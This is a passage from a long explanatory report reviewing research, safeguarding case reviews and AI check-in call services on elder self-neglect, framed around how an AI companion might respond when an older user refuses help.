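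Larger databases don't settle this. *Elder Mistreatment, Mortality, and Hospital Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries, 2015–2018* (Pappadis, Wood and colleagues, 2022) studied deaths and readmissions among 11,023 older Americans whom hospitals had diagnosed with mistreatment. It mainly compared patients whose primary diagnosis was mistreatment with those for whom it was a secondary diagnosis, so it can't show how either group would have fared without mistreatment.

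People who neglect themselves are also more likely to be abused or neglected by others. *Elder Self-Neglect Is Associated With Increased Risk for Elder Abuse* followed 10,333 older people in Chicago, of whom 1,460 had a report of self-neglect and 180 a report of abuse. After adjustment, those reported for self-neglect had 1.75 times the odds of a later abuse report and 2.09 times the odds of a later report of neglect by a carer. The median gap between self-neglect and abuse was three and a half years.

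A relative chosen as the named contact might take over the user's shopping and bank card after the companion calls. This could help her a great deal, or the relative might begin to exploit her. The companion therefore shouldn't assume that the call has ended the danger.

### The Cleveland experiment

*A research and demonstration project of protective services* (Blenkner, Bloom and Nielsen, 1971) describes the best-known and most discouraging trial of intensive help. In the 1960s the Benjamin Rose Institute, a Cleveland charity for older people, took 164 people whom local agencies thought unable to look after themselves and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had a year of help from experienced caseworkers, who could call on doctors, lawyers, home helps and money. The other group had Cleveland's ordinary services.

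After a year, about a quarter of the people who received the intensive service had died, compared with just under a fifth of the others. About a third of the recipients had entered an institution, compared with a fifth of the others. Blenkner and colleagues suspected that the caseworkers had moved frail people into institutions too readily, and that the moves had hastened some deaths.

The trial soon became part of a wider dispute about social work. In *Is casework effective?* (1973), Fischer reviewed controlled studies of professional casework with many kinds of client and concluded that clients tended to deteriorate in about half of them. Defenders of casework then reanalyzed the Cleveland data. In *The Effect of Casework* (1976), Berger and Piliavin argued that the intensive group had been older and more impaired from the start, despite random assignment, and that the difference in survival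 was unreliable once this was taken into account. In *Protective Services Reanalyzed* (1983), Dunkle and colleagues also challenged the conclusion that the service had harmed people.

The intensive group had 76 members, so a difference of seven percentage points comes to about five deaths. Chance could easily produce that difference, even if the two groups were equally ill at the start. The difference in admissions is larger and less likely to be due to chance. But the caseworkers helped arrange admissions, so that difference reflects how they chose to help as much as how the clients fared.

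The trial gives good reason to doubt that more help is always better, though it doesn't prove that intensive help kills people. It also shows how help can lead to a result the person never wanted. Nursing homes, medicine and community services have changed greatly since the 1960s, so we shouldn't apply the Cleveland percentages to Mrs Hallam. But her companion's reports could still lead a worried professional to recommend residential care, and she might then lose her home.

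### The Texas clinics

Half a century later the same institute, now the Benjamin Rose Institute on Aging, helped test a gentler service in Texas with WellMed, a large healthcare company, and the state's APS. The researchers wanted to reach people at risk before self-neglect began.

The team randomly assigned 19 primary care clinics to offer either the new service or usual care. They searched the clinics' medical records for older or disabled adults with at least one risk factor, such as depression, dementia, substance abuse, trouble with everyday tasks or an earlier report to APS. Over 2,000 patients qualified. The team invited a random sample of them, and about 480 agreed to take part.

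In the intervention clinics, a social worker visited each participant at home, screened them for self-neglect and abuse, drew up a care plan and followed it up for four months. The comparison patients had usual care, which included social work services and allowed doctors to consult an APS specialist based in the company.

In *Evaluating an Intervention to Prevent Self-Neglect in Vulnerable Adult Healthcare Patients* (Rose, Ejaz and colleagues, 2019), social workers found concerns related to self-neglect in 61% of the 287 people they visited. They reported only seven of these people to Adult Protective Services (APS) for suspected abuse, neglect or exploitation. *Lessons Learned from a Five-Year Study on Preventing Self-Neglect* (Ejaz and Reynolds, 2024) concluded that the at-risk patients were generally not neglecting themselves, though they had many other needs.

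The gap between 61% and seven people shows why a companion shouldn't report every concern to APS. A checklist can pick up an empty fridge, a missed appointment or a loose stair rail, and each may deserve a conversation. But reporting all of them would have overwhelmed APS with people who mostly needed help with groceries or home repairs.

The social workers did much better when they decided for themselves whom to report. In *Findings from an Innovative Prevention Intervention for Self-Neglect in Primary Care*, a summary of the trial's 2022 final report, Reynolds and Ejaz write that APS confirmed 70% of the self-neglect allegations made by the project's social workers, compared with 45.7% nationally. These percentages are positive predictive values, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. However, the 70% comes from a handful of cases, reported by trained people who had been inside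 the clients' homes.

#### Reports to APS

Over 12 months, APS received reports about 24 people in the intervention group (about 8%) and eight in the comparison group (about 4%). The higher rate does not prove that the service made people worse, because its social workers were in people's homes and could see what doctors in the other clinics could not. The 12 months also began four months before people joined the study, so some of the reports had nothing to do with the service.

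Fewer than half of the 62 allegations in those reports concerned self-neglect. A visitor checking on someone's tablets may discover that a nephew is emptying their bank account, so a service that looks for self-neglect also needs to know how to respond to financial abuse.

#### Depression

The researchers interviewed participants again after four months. Rose, Ejaz and Reynolds (2021), in *Predictors of Depression in Healthcare Patients at Risk of Self-Neglect*, analysed 444 of them and found no significant difference in depression between the two groups. Regardless of group, people were more depressed if they were younger, in poorer health, lonelier or less supported by others.

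A later analysis gave a more hopeful result for people who had more trouble managing everyday tasks. Their depression scores rose less in the intervention group than in the comparison group. Reynolds and Ejaz think that the service protected these patients, and that a longer one might have done more.

That may be right, since someone who can't cook or bathe alone has the most to gain from practical help. But the overall comparison had already shown no difference when the researchers said they would look at subgroups. If a team checks enough subgroups, one is likely to show a benefit by chance. The same pattern would have to appear in another trial before a company could rely on it.

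#### Needs and services

The social workers identified 823 needs and offered over 1,100 services. The most common needs were food assistance (63% of the people they visited) and changes to the home (53%). They met about 65% of the needs at some point, and refusals were one obstacle to meeting the rest.

These are impressive figures for four months' work with mostly poor patients, over two-thirds of them Hispanic. But the comparison clinics have no matching count, so nobody can tell how many of the needs usual care would have met. A patient who receives a food parcel may also still have little appetite. Reynolds and Ejaz don't compare the two groups' deaths, hospital stays, weight or use of medicines, the outcomes that would matter most to Mrs Hallam.

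In *Adult Maltreatment Outcomes of a Targeted Case Management Intervention for Self-Neglect* (2022), Reynolds, Ejaz and Rose report that average scores on a maltreatment screening tool fell from 0.24 to 0.14 over the four months, and suggest that case management could reduce self-neglect. The design is too weak to support this suggestion, because they measured the change only in the group that received the service. Most people reported no recent abuse at the start, and those with high scores at one interview will often have lower scores at the next without any help. The tool also measured maltreatment in general, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that anyone was eating better.

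The two groups may also have differed before the service began, even though the team had assigned the clinics at random. The final intervention group had 285 members and the comparison group 192. Ejaz and Reynolds explain that patients interviewed at home responded more readily than those interviewed at a clinic or elsewhere. A frail or withdrawn person might let a social worker in but not travel to a clinic.

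The trial still showed that home visits of this kind are practical. According to the Administration for Community Living's *Elder Justice Innovation Grant* page, researchers are now giving the service a harder test in Oklahoma, with people who are already APS clients.

### Trials with people already known to APS

In *Feasibility of intervention in elder self-neglecters* (2018), Lee, Burnett and colleagues in Houston tested whether people with self-neglect confirmed by Adult Protective Services (APS) would stay in a trial. An earlier study of 44 people who neglected themselves had found vitamin D deficiency and poor physical performance in 16 of them. The team therefore gave one group a high dose of vitamin D once a month and the other a low dose, and watched each person swallow it. After five months, half of the low-dose group switched to the high dose.

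Of 94 people referred to the trial, 59 agreed to take part. The team enrolled 49 after further checks, and 35 finished the ten months. Lee and colleagues see this as evidence against the assumption that people who neglect themselves resist all care. They also call the trial the first clinical intervention in this population.

A person who has turned away doctors for years may still accept one vitamin D capsule a month from a visitor who asks for nothing else. That is a far smaller request than the ones Mrs Hallam has refused, so her companion could reasonably try smaller requests too. But the trial measured willingness to take part, so it can't show whether the vitamin D or the monthly visit made anyone healthier.

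The same research group favours a much fuller response, the comprehensive geriatric assessment, which examines an older person's illnesses, memory, mood, daily functioning and home together and ends in a treatment plan. *Medical Implications of Elder Abuse*, by Reyes-Ortiz, Burnett and colleagues, calls it best practice for evaluating self-neglect when combined with a capacity assessment. Yet a Houston funding application listed by Grantome, a database of research grants, acknowledged that no empirical evidence supported adding the assessment to APS's work.

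The Houston researchers designed a trial to find out. They planned to recruit 100 people aged 65 or over with confirmed self-neglect and compare APS help alone with APS help plus the assessment, according to MedPath's *Multidimensional Assessment and Intervention for Elder Self-Neglect*. They excluded people with a terminal illness and anyone with impaired decision-making who had no proxy, so Mrs Hallam in version C could have joined only if her son or somebody else was available to decide for her.

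In Maine, the RISE programme works alongside Adult Protective Services (APS) and offers enhanced services for longer than an ordinary APS case lasts. In *Effect of RISE on Repeat Elder Abuse and Self-Neglect Investigations*, Lewis, MacNeil and colleagues (2023) set out to compare repeat investigations with and without RISE, using records of 1,947 cases.

According to USC, nearly half of Adult Protective Services clients with confirmed self-neglect have at least one earlier report, so closing a case often fails to end the problem. Repeat investigations are therefore worth counting, but they are a weak measure of health. A person may avoid a second investigation because she recovered, moved in with her daughter, died, or lost the last neighbour who would have reported her.

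### Treatment for hoarding

Psychologists have done more controlled research on hoarding than on any other form of self-neglect. The usual treatment is a version of cognitive behavioural therapy in which people practise sorting, discarding and resisting new acquisitions, and examine the beliefs that make parting with things painful. In *Waitlist-controlled trial of cognitive behavior therapy for hoarding disorder* (2010), Steketee and colleagues randomly assigned 46 people to start treatment immediately or wait 12 weeks, and those who started immediately improved more.

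In *Cognitive behavioral therapy for hoarding disorder* (2015), Tolin and colleagues combined the results of ten studies. They found a large average reduction in symptoms, but most patients still hoarded at a clinical level after treatment. Many of the studies had no comparison group, so the average includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment.

A trial by Ayers and colleagues (2018) is closely relevant to version B, in which Mrs Hallam agrees and then does nothing. It studied 58 older adults who hoarded. Half had a treatment called CREST, which trains people in planning, remembering and solving problems before they practise discarding possessions. The others had case management, in which a professional arranged services and support. Hoarding fell by about 38% with CREST and 25% with case management.

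The result suggests that people who struggle to carry out their plans can learn to do it better, and that practical help alone also has some benefit. A companion could use some of the method, for instance by agreeing with Mrs Hallam exactly when she will open the box and what she will do if she feels sick. But the people in the trial had sought treatment for a problem they recognised, and trained clinicians worked with them for months. The result may not apply to a woman who promises to take her tablets just to change the subject.

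### Why the trials say little about refusal

Dahl and colleagues searched the literature on self-neglect in older people up to 2016 and kept 90 publications. These included 42 quantitative studies (many on risk factors or prevalence), 13 small case studies and three systematic reviews. The work they reviewed supported help tailored to the individual by a team of different professionals, though they called this only potentially the most effective approach. They also noted that building trust often takes more time than professionals can reasonably give.

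The later trials have not changed that assessment much. They measured depression, needs, willingness to take part and clutter. The cohort studies give most cause for concern about deaths, but no trial of self-neglect since Cleveland has been large enough to detect a change in them. If 20% of people reported for self-neglect would die within a year and a good programme could cut this to 15%, a trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomised whole clinics, as the Texas team did, would need more people.

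People who refuse help are largely missing from the evidence. In Texas, only about 30% of those invited took part, even though the researchers paid $25 to $35 for an interview and learned to soften the word "self-neglect" when recruiting. In the vitamin D trial, 35 of the 94 people referred completed it. A newer trial of RISE at four sites in California, Ohio and Texas, listed by Syfrah, excludes APS clients who refuse services. Ethics committees have good reasons to insist on consent, but as a result researchers mostly learn how to help people who have already agreed to take part.

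In their model of severe self-neglect, Pickens and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that when a person refuses nursing, medical or social help, their health, hygiene and surroundings will progressively decline. That is plausible, but the person may also have refused because they were already declining. They also treat refusal as unawareness of danger, which doesn't describe Mrs Hallam in version A well.

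None of these trials shows whether a user would do better if her companion mentioned her tablets every week, once a month or never again. Practitioners describe people who accepted help after months of patient contact, but these accounts don't show how many others received the same contact and still refused help.

Researchers could test this without forcing treatment on anyone. If users agreed at the start, a company could randomly vary what its companion does after a user refuses help. One group might get a smaller offer of help a week later, and another might hear nothing more unless their condition changed. The researchers would then need to follow everyone through medical records, including people who refused every offer and people who stopped talking to the companion because it had asked again.

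## Reviews of deaths and interviews with practitioners and people who self-neglect

The trials mostly enrolled people who were willing to take part. Researchers have learned more about refusal from English reviews of deaths, and from interviews with practitioners and people who neglected themselves.

### What the reviews cover

A Safeguarding Adults Review examines how agencies in England worked together to protect an adult with care and support needs. Under section 44 of the Care Act, a safeguarding board must arrange one when there is good reason to worry about this joint work and the adult has either died from known or suspected abuse or neglect or survived serious abuse or neglect. The reviewer reads each agency's records, meets the staff and recommends changes, but doesn't assign blame or re-examine the cause of death, which the coroner determines.

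Self-neglect is the most common subject of these reviews. The first national analysis found it in 45% of 231 reviews from April 2017 to March 2019. *Second national analysis of safeguarding adult reviews* (Preston-Shoot, Braye and colleagues) found it in 60% of the 652 reviews that boards completed over the next four years. About half of the 861 people in those reviews had neglected themselves.

The rise may have more to do with which cases boards choose to review than with how common self-neglect is. Boards use their discretion very differently. Greater London had the most reviews per head but the second-fewest section 42 enquiries, while the North East had the fewest reviews and the most enquiries. Eight boards appear to have completed no reviews in the four years.

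Most of the people were younger than Mrs Hallam. Where the reviews gave an age, 54% of those who had neglected themselves were between 41 and 70, and 23% were over 70. A company that looked for self-neglect only among its oldest users would miss many people like these. Across all 652 reviews, whatever their subject, 47% featured someone living alone, 46% substance misuse and 14% diabetes.

Reviews are a poor guide to how often any response works, because boards mostly review cases that ended badly. Only four of the adults in the cases covered by *Self-Neglect and Safeguarding Adult Reviews* were still alive. Reviews are also rare. *'They don't want them to have capacity'* (Aspinwall-Roberts, Fleming and colleagues, 2022) cites official figures of nearly 13,000 completed section 42 enquiries in 2020–21 that were mainly about self-neglect. Boards finished roughly 100 reviews a year that featured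 self-neglect.

Suppose agencies failed to hold a joint meeting in eight out of ten fatal cases. This would help explain the deaths only if agencies held joint meetings more often for people who survived, and boards seldom review survivors' cases. A single review is more useful for tracing what happened to each warning.

### The review of John's death

In *Safeguarding Adults Review for John*, Millar (2026) traced the seven weeks before an ambulance crew found a 77-year-old man dead at his home in Ealing, west London.

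John and his sister Jane, who was 83, had moved into sheltered housing in December 2022. They had no other known family. They chose a "no contact" tenancy, so staff did not make the usual wellbeing checks. Housing staff knew them as polite, private people who walked their dog. John stopped attending GP appointments in early 2023.

On 30 September 2024, an ambulance crew went to their home because Jane had missed appointments, and found her dead. John seemed confused and said she was asleep. The food in the home was out of date. The next day, the police sent a referral to the council's intake team for adult social care. The referral was graded green, which at that time set no deadline for a response, and nobody acted on it.

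In mid-October the coroner referred Jane for a public funeral. The Client Financial Affairs team, which took up the referral, noted that John might have dementia and contacted the police and the housing service. On 23 October, housing staff sent adult social care an urgent safeguarding concern. Someone forwarded it internally two weeks later, but the intake team had a backlog of police referrals in its mailbox and did not enter the concern in the case system, so social workers and their managers couldn't see it.

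John missed a GP appointment on 7 November, but this did not raise concern. Housing staff knocked on his door on 15 and 18 November and got no answer, though a neighbour reported hearing a dog. On 19 November the financial team pressed the council again, and the intake team discovered that nobody had dealt with the police referral. The police said they could check on him only if there was immediate danger to life or limb. Housing staff rang the NHS advice line and the ambulance service. A crew went that evening and found John dead, with his dog.

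Millar's chronology records a missed appointment, two unanswered visits and a tenancy agreement from two years earlier, but it doesn't record John refusing help at any point after his sister's death. He may have wanted to be left alone, or he may have been too confused or ill to come to the door.

He had also agreed to the "no contact" tenancy while he lived with Jane, who could have fetched help. The chronology doesn't record anyone asking whether he still wanted it once he lived alone. It doesn't list any assessment of his mental capacity either, although staff suspected dementia within three weeks of Jane's death.

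An AI companion that talked to John every day might have noticed sooner that he had stopped answering. But the police, the housing staff and the financial team had already recognised the danger, and another message to the council could have gone to the same mailbox. A companion that alerts a service therefore has to find out whether anybody has visited, and try another way to get help if nobody has. If someone the user lives with dies, the companion should also ask again about any wish the user has expressed to be left alone.

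### Refusals in other reviews

In other cases, people clearly did refuse help. *Safeguarding Adults Review Sarah* concerns a woman in her forties who, like John, had just lost the relative she lived with. Her aunt and uncle feared that she couldn't look after herself without her father and approached several agencies. The police, housing, health and social care services all knew of the concerns, but when they tried to contact her, she declined or didn't reply. She too was dead at home three months after her father died.

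Eric, who was 81 and had become depressed as he aged, took to his bed and refused food, water, care and treatment. According to Salford Safeguarding Adults Board's *SAR Eric* (2020), he went to hospital only after professionals judged that he lacked mental capacity, and he died there of starvation soon afterwards. *The evidence-base for working with adults who self-neglect* (Preston-Shoot, 2023) reports that he began consistently refusing in mid-September 2019 and died in October. When someone has stopped eating and drinking, professionals may have only days or weeks to determine whether that person has the capacity to decide.

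MS was a 63-year-old Kurdish man with limited English who died at the London bus stop where he lived. He had spent five months in a nursing home, then declined a hotel room and returned to the bus stop. Preston-Shoot reports that practitioners could not agree on whether he had capacity and never reached a decision. Other people had reported safeguarding concerns about him, but the council did not open a section 42 enquiry.

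Hazel, who died at 55, was dependent on alcohol, had diabetes and liver disease, and refused care and treatment. She sometimes also refused to let agencies share their concerns about her. Preston-Shoot argues that the Data Protection Act allows agencies to share information without consent to protect an adult at risk. But the Act's conditions hardly cover a refusal by someone able to consent, so it mattered whether Hazel had the mental capacity to decide. Preston-Shoot asks whether anyone considered how drinking affected that capacity.

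In June 2026, Somerset Safeguarding Adults Board (2026) published a review of the death of Neville, who died from lung disease complicated by flu. He lived alone in squalor and tended to drop out of specialist care, but he attended some appointments when someone prompted him or when he was acutely unwell. An AI companion could give that sort of prompt, but it would still need to ask about food and the state of the home, because someone who attends appointments can still have no food in the house.

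Preston-Shoot also lists failures that the first national analysis found. Professionals accepted refusals without exploring them, relied on what people said about themselves, did not assess mental capacity, and assumed that people had chosen to live that way. *On not learning from self-neglect safeguarding adult reviews* concludes that the reviews offer only limited analysis of what helps or prevents good practice, so they are less informative about why these failures keep happening.

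### Interprofessional curiosity

David Orr's survey of safeguarding boards' policies was part of a larger study that tried to answer that question, funded by England's National Institute for Health and Care Research. In *Improving collaborative inter-agency systems and practice in self-neglect*, Orr, Morrison and colleagues (2026) used a realist review, a method for identifying the mechanisms that make a way of working succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. They drew on 41 research publications, 273 Safeguarding Adults Reviews and 85 boards' policies. They also interviewed 69 practitioners and managers, 16 people who had experienced self-neglect and two family carers.

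Safeguarding trainers urge staff to show "professional curiosity", which means looking beyond the first answer a person gives. Orr and colleagues conclude that staff also need "interprofessional curiosity". For example, a housing officer would ask what the district nurse knows about a tenant, what the nurse can do, and what the nurse assumes the housing officer is doing.

Individual staff can't sustain this on their own. Orr, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Interprofessional collaboration to support people experiencing self-neglect*, identify four elements that reinforce one another:

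- policies and procedures that give agencies a common framework;
- an understanding of each other's roles and of the task;
- a shared view of the whole person and their situation;
- managers who monitor the work and secure commitment, learning and resources for it.

John's case shows why that support is needed. The financial team and the housing staff were curious about him and kept asking other agencies what was happening. But the police referral had no deadline, and the housing referral was stuck in a backlog.

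*Navigating the challenges of collaborative inter-agency practice in supporting people experiencing self-neglect* (2025), an article on the interviews, groups nine more detailed theories under similar headings. It gives the number of practitioners as 78 rather than 69, probably because that figure includes nine follow-up interviews.

The practitioners may not be typical. According to the University of Sussex's *Collaborative working to support people experiencing self-neglect*, they came from five board areas that were already engaged with self-neglect. Staff in areas that had given it little thought might describe different problems. The researchers tried out their ideas in four workshops and surveyed the staff who took part, but the responses can't show whether fewer people came to harm.

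### How agencies use findings about capacity

Aspinwall-Roberts and colleagues studied how agencies handle mental capacity. In 2016 and 2017 they interviewed 245 people in two English council areas. The interviewees came from 17 professions and included social workers, nurses, paramedics, housing officers and fire service staff. The researchers mostly interviewed existing teams together, to hear how colleagues discussed the subject among themselves, and then analysed the transcripts for common themes.

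Many interviewees did not understand the Mental Capacity Act. Members of one housing team disagreed about whether clients had to go to hospital for an assessment. Others weren't sure whether an assessor judged one decision or the person's capacity in general.

Many also wanted somebody else to do the assessments. The police and fire services left them to others, although the Act doesn't exclude any profession. Paramedics did assess people, but feared that a mistake could lead to an assault charge or the loss of their registration. Social workers thought they carried out most of the assessments, sometimes on people they had never met. One said that agencies passed people who neglected themselves to each other like "hot potatoes".

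The title comes from some interviewees' suspicion that social services preferred to find that a person had capacity, because they could then treat the refusal as the person's right and close the case. A housing officer called the presumption of capacity "a gift to some people". Community nurses described referring the same person repeatedly and getting the same reply each time.

Other interviewees, mainly social workers, suspected instead that other agencies wanted people to be found to lack capacity, because social services would then have to take responsibility and might move them into residential care. On these accounts, an agency could use either finding to avoid responsibility for the person.

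The study records what professionals believed about one another. The researchers didn't examine the assessments, so they can't show how often professionals distorted them to suit an employer. Most agencies thought they applied the Act properly and others did not, and they can't all have been right. People with strong views may also have been more likely to volunteer.

Still, Aspinwall-Roberts and colleagues cite an analysis in which 40% of the capacity cases before the Court of Protection involved a dispute between professionals. In CT's case, described earlier, clinicians and social workers mostly took opposite sides across nine assessments.

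How a companion describes Mrs Hallam could therefore affect what happens to her. A busy team may close her case if the companion reports that she "understands the risks", and someone may start looking for a care home if it reports that she "lacks capacity". The companion would do better to report the dates on which she promised to take her tablets, what she later said she had done, and what nobody has checked.

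### How practitioners gain people's trust

For *Self-neglect policy and practice*, Braye, Orr and Preston-Shoot (2014) interviewed 20 managers, 42 practitioners and 29 people who used services, in ten English council areas, about what had worked. No single method stood out. Practitioners and the people they helped most often credited a relationship built up slowly through repeated visits from the same worker. Many services were not set up for this, and some practitioners had to adapt their usual procedures to stay involved.

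Workers often began with a practical offer, such as a fridge, a heater or help with claiming benefits. People found these easier to accept than advice about how they lived. Once they trusted the worker, they might accept help with the home, and often they accepted help with personal care last. On this evidence, a companion that opens every conversation with Mrs Hallam by bringing up her tablets might do better to help her replace a broken kettle first, provided that she is in no immediate danger.

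Practitioners also tried to learn about the person's life. Trauma and loss came up often in the interviews, and objects that looked like rubbish could matter to someone because of their past. Braye (2023), in *Safeguarding People Who Self-Neglect*, quotes one person who, as a child, could keep toys only by hiding them, and another who wanted things that had belonged to other people because they gave a sense of connection. Preston-Shoot describes a man called Keith who hoarded to keep people away. If a worker had cleared his home without knowing this, he would have lost his protection and still been afraid.

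People valued honesty about what was wrong as well as patience, and one praised a worker who "doesn't beat around the bush". SCIE's *Key research messages* describes effective practice as open about both risks and options. Braye adds that workers should be especially frank when they may have to use legal powers. For a companion, this honesty would include telling Mrs Hallam in advance what it will and won't tell other people.

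It is less clear from these interviews whether a machine could build the same kind of trust. A companion has time to talk every evening, which many social workers don't have. But one person's highest praise for a worker was that they had "been human", and the workers in these accounts also brought heaters and helped to clean.

The interviews also don't show how often the slow approach succeeds. Braye and colleagues were looking for work that had gone well, and the 29 people had stayed in touch with services long enough to be interviewed. Anyone who had permanently refused contact with a patient, honest worker was unlikely to be among them. A person who is already recovering may also find it easier to keep seeing a worker, so some of these relationships could have been a result of improvement as well as a cause.

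Support for this approach is narrower than the number of publications recommending it suggests. Braye, Orr and Preston-Shoot conducted the interviews. Braye and Preston-Shoot also worked on the national analysis, Orr worked on the realist review, and Preston-Shoot wrote the review of Eric's death. They know the subject well, but their publications don't independently confirm one another.

### Accounts by people who neglected themselves

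Among the people Braye quotes, one used to wake up and cry at the state of the home. Another had come to believe "I'm unimportant", and so didn't care about looking or smelling bad. A third found washing and putting on clean clothes exhausting. Preston-Shoot concludes from accounts like these that calling self-neglect a lifestyle choice is a mistake.

That goes too far as a general rule. Another interviewee said their standards hadn't slipped, because they had never been high. People who were content with how they lived also had less reason to accept help, so they were less likely to be interviewed. Still, the accounts justify kindly asking Mrs Hallam why she refuses. She may think she isn't worth the trouble, or she may prefer her evenings without nausea, and her first answer may be the same in either case.

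Several people had expected professionals to condemn them, and someone who expects blame has good reason to say that everything is fine. One expected a furious telling-off and could hardly believe it when the workers said they had come to help.

People also said that help could feel like force even when nobody used legal powers. One said that if a worker was too bossy, "I will put my feet down and go like a stubborn mule". Another warned that people start to panic when a worker is pushy, because it feels like interference in their lives. For a person who said "hoarding is my mind", clearing the house would mean losing part of themselves. An AI companion could cause the same resistance just by repeating itself.

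People did not always want to be left to manage alone. One complained that tenancy support workers had left all the work to them, and preferred a worker who arrived, said what needed doing and suggested they start cleaning together. That worker was quite directive, but this seems to have been welcome because the worker shared the job and asked before starting.

Practitioners sometimes used coercion, reluctantly, when a person could barely survive in their conditions or when other people were in extreme danger. Braye and colleagues found that people deeply disliked being directed, but that forced intervention led to improvement in some cases. In those cases the worker had been honest and sympathetic, and the intervention was part of a longer relationship. People who broke off all contact after a forced clearance were unlikely to be interviewed, so these accounts may make coercion look less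 damaging than it is.

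## Check-in calls and companion robots already in use

Local governments in South Korea already use AI to telephone tens of thousands of older people, many of whom live alone. The governments worry above all about people dying alone and unnoticed. *AI companion dolls offer comfort to South Korea's ageing population* (Devadasan, 2026) reports 3,920 such deaths in 2024.

The best-documented service is CLOVA CareCall, from the Korean internet company Naver, which press reports also call Talking Buddy. It began in 2020 as an automated call to check whether people had a fever. By March 2025, it was calling about 30,000 people on behalf of 140 institutions, as Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*.

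### How a phone call becomes an alert

Kang and colleagues describe how the service works, as do Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*. A call goes through these steps:

1. A worker at a public institution registers the person, who must first agree and can withdraw later.
2. CareCall rings once or twice a week. If nobody answers, it tries up to three more times, then reports the missed call to the institution.
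3. A language model chats with the person for a few minutes and asks about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out.
4. Other software labels each of these five topics positive, negative or unknown. It also looks for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain, dizziness, high fever or trouble breathing.
5. A social worker sees the labels and alerts on a screen and can play the recording.
6. If something seems wrong, the worker rings the person and arranges help if they need it.

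*'They said AI saved me'* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star, describes a person who mentioned discomfort from a fractured rib. "Pain around the chest" appeared in red on the social worker's screen.

CareCall alerts public workers but doesn't call relatives. Naver trained the model not to promise things it couldn't do, such as calling a user's daughter. It still makes mistakes. It once offered to send bags of rice to someone short of money, and a loud television can interfere with it.

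The labels lose a lot of detail. If Mrs Hallam said she had eaten supper, the software would probably record a positive answer for meals, even if she had eaten toast four nights in a row. A social worker would learn about the toast only if they listened to the calls or the system compared one call with the next. The early version of Naver's system could not refer to earlier calls, and some users found it impersonal. Naver added a memory feature in August 2022.

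People do much of the work of running chatbot check-in calls. For a pilot in the summer of 2022, the Seoul government hired 14 part-time workers to monitor a chatbot's calls to 301 people in their forties to sixties, most of them on welfare. The workers whom Jo and colleagues interviewed did 16 hours a week. If all 14 did the same, they had about 45 minutes a week for each user. They also handled requests for social services that the chatbot could not meet.

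### Two rescues and the question of permission

In late 2024, Chung Yun-hee was vomiting in her bathroom on the outskirts of Seoul when Talking Buddy rang. She was in her seventies and too ill to manage more than a few strained words before hanging up. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours she was having surgery for an acute hernia. She told the reporter that her doctors said AI had saved her.

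ElliQ, a talking robot about the size of a small table lamp, lets users name people they would like it to contact. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, Dor Skuler, who runs the company that makes ElliQ, describes a woman who repeatedly told the robot she felt unwell. It asked whether it could tell her contact. She went to the emergency department, where doctors found that a urinary infection had turned into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

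Skuler says ElliQ "doesn't do anything without a user's permission". This rule respects the user's privacy, and it worked in her case because she evidently didn't object. But sepsis often causes confusion, so a patient may refuse help without being able to weigh the danger. Applied strictly, the rule would not have got help for the four people in Houston who at first refused urgent care during a medical emergency.

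CareCall's rule would have worked better for those four if they had said anything that triggered an alert. Chung had no chance to agree or refuse during the call, but people agree to monitoring when they join, and the alert goes to a worker whose job is to check on them. If Mrs Hallam's companion rang her son without asking her, she would have much more reason than Chung to feel betrayed.

These stories come from the companies, the staff who run the services and the press. Social workers told the New York Times that Talking Buddy had flagged hundreds of emergencies. They also said that when a woman with mild dementia got lost, officials found her because she answered its scheduled call. The stories don't include emergencies that the calls missed, and some of the people might have found help anyway.

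Madrid's PALOMA system calls people over 75 who live alone and asks about loneliness and social needs. City staff review the cases that seem to need attention. In the pilot, more than 2,000 of over 5,000 calls led to a full conversation. OECD figures in ICT&Health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) show that 646 people, roughly a third of those who completed a conversation, asked the city to follow up. This suggests that many older people will accept contact if someone offers it. The figures don't show what help the 646 people received, or how the people who never completed a conversation were doing.

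### Naver's evidence that the calls save lives

NAVER's *CareCall Social Value Measurement* (2026), an evaluation by researchers at Yonsei University, estimates that solitary deaths increased 44.2% less in regions with CareCall than in regions without it. The comparison covers only two provinces with the service and two without, so any other change in one of the four could have produced the difference. It also counts deaths at every age, although people aged 60 or over made up fewer than half of solitary deaths in 2021.

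The evaluation compares hospital use in 43 districts with CareCall and 43 without. Emergency department visits by people aged 60 or over fell by 9.2% in the CareCall districts, relative to the others. Something other than the calls probably explains most of this drop. If 1% of a district's older residents received the calls and none of them ever visited an emergency department again, total visits by older residents would fall by about 1%, or perhaps a few per cent if those residents had been unusually frequent visitors.

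The researchers also estimated that the service was worth 14.4 billion won to the institutions they surveyed. About three-quarters of this is for suicides and solitary deaths prevented. But they calculated that share by multiplying the number of risks that staff said CareCall had detected by the full cost of a death, which assumes that every person at risk would otherwise have died.

Some of the alerts are false alarms. Chung Hae-jin, who supervises the service in Gyeonggi province, told the New York Times that older people often say they are so weak they are ready to die. Staff ring them and often find them "as cheerful as a lark".

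The savings in staff time were small. Institutions saved about 15.5 million won by spending less time on phone calls, or roughly 870 hours at the hourly wage the evaluation used, but some other administrative costs rose. A council that buys the service to find people in trouble will therefore probably still need staff to help them.

### Who talks and who never answers

*AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of two public call services in Seoul. One used a language model for open-ended conversation and the other followed a script. The researchers analysed transcripts from 2024 and divided people into two groups by how much they said.

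The talkative group averaged 1.36 Korean word units per turn, compared with 0.50 for the quiet group. Words for pain, anxiety and resignation were 2.7 to 3.4 times as common in the talkative group, even after the researchers adjusted for its longer answers. Both groups expressed thanks at almost the same rate.

Polite thanks are therefore a poor sign that somebody is well. In version B, Mrs Hallam thanks her companion every evening but leaves her tablets in the box, so a system that counted her thanks as a good sign would be wrong about her every time.

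Yesil concludes that rigid scripts suppress signs of distress. This is plausible, since people who used the open-ended service were more likely to be in the talkative group. But people weren't randomly assigned to the services, and someone in more pain may have more to say. The study can't show how many of the quiet people were hiding distress rather than having little to report.

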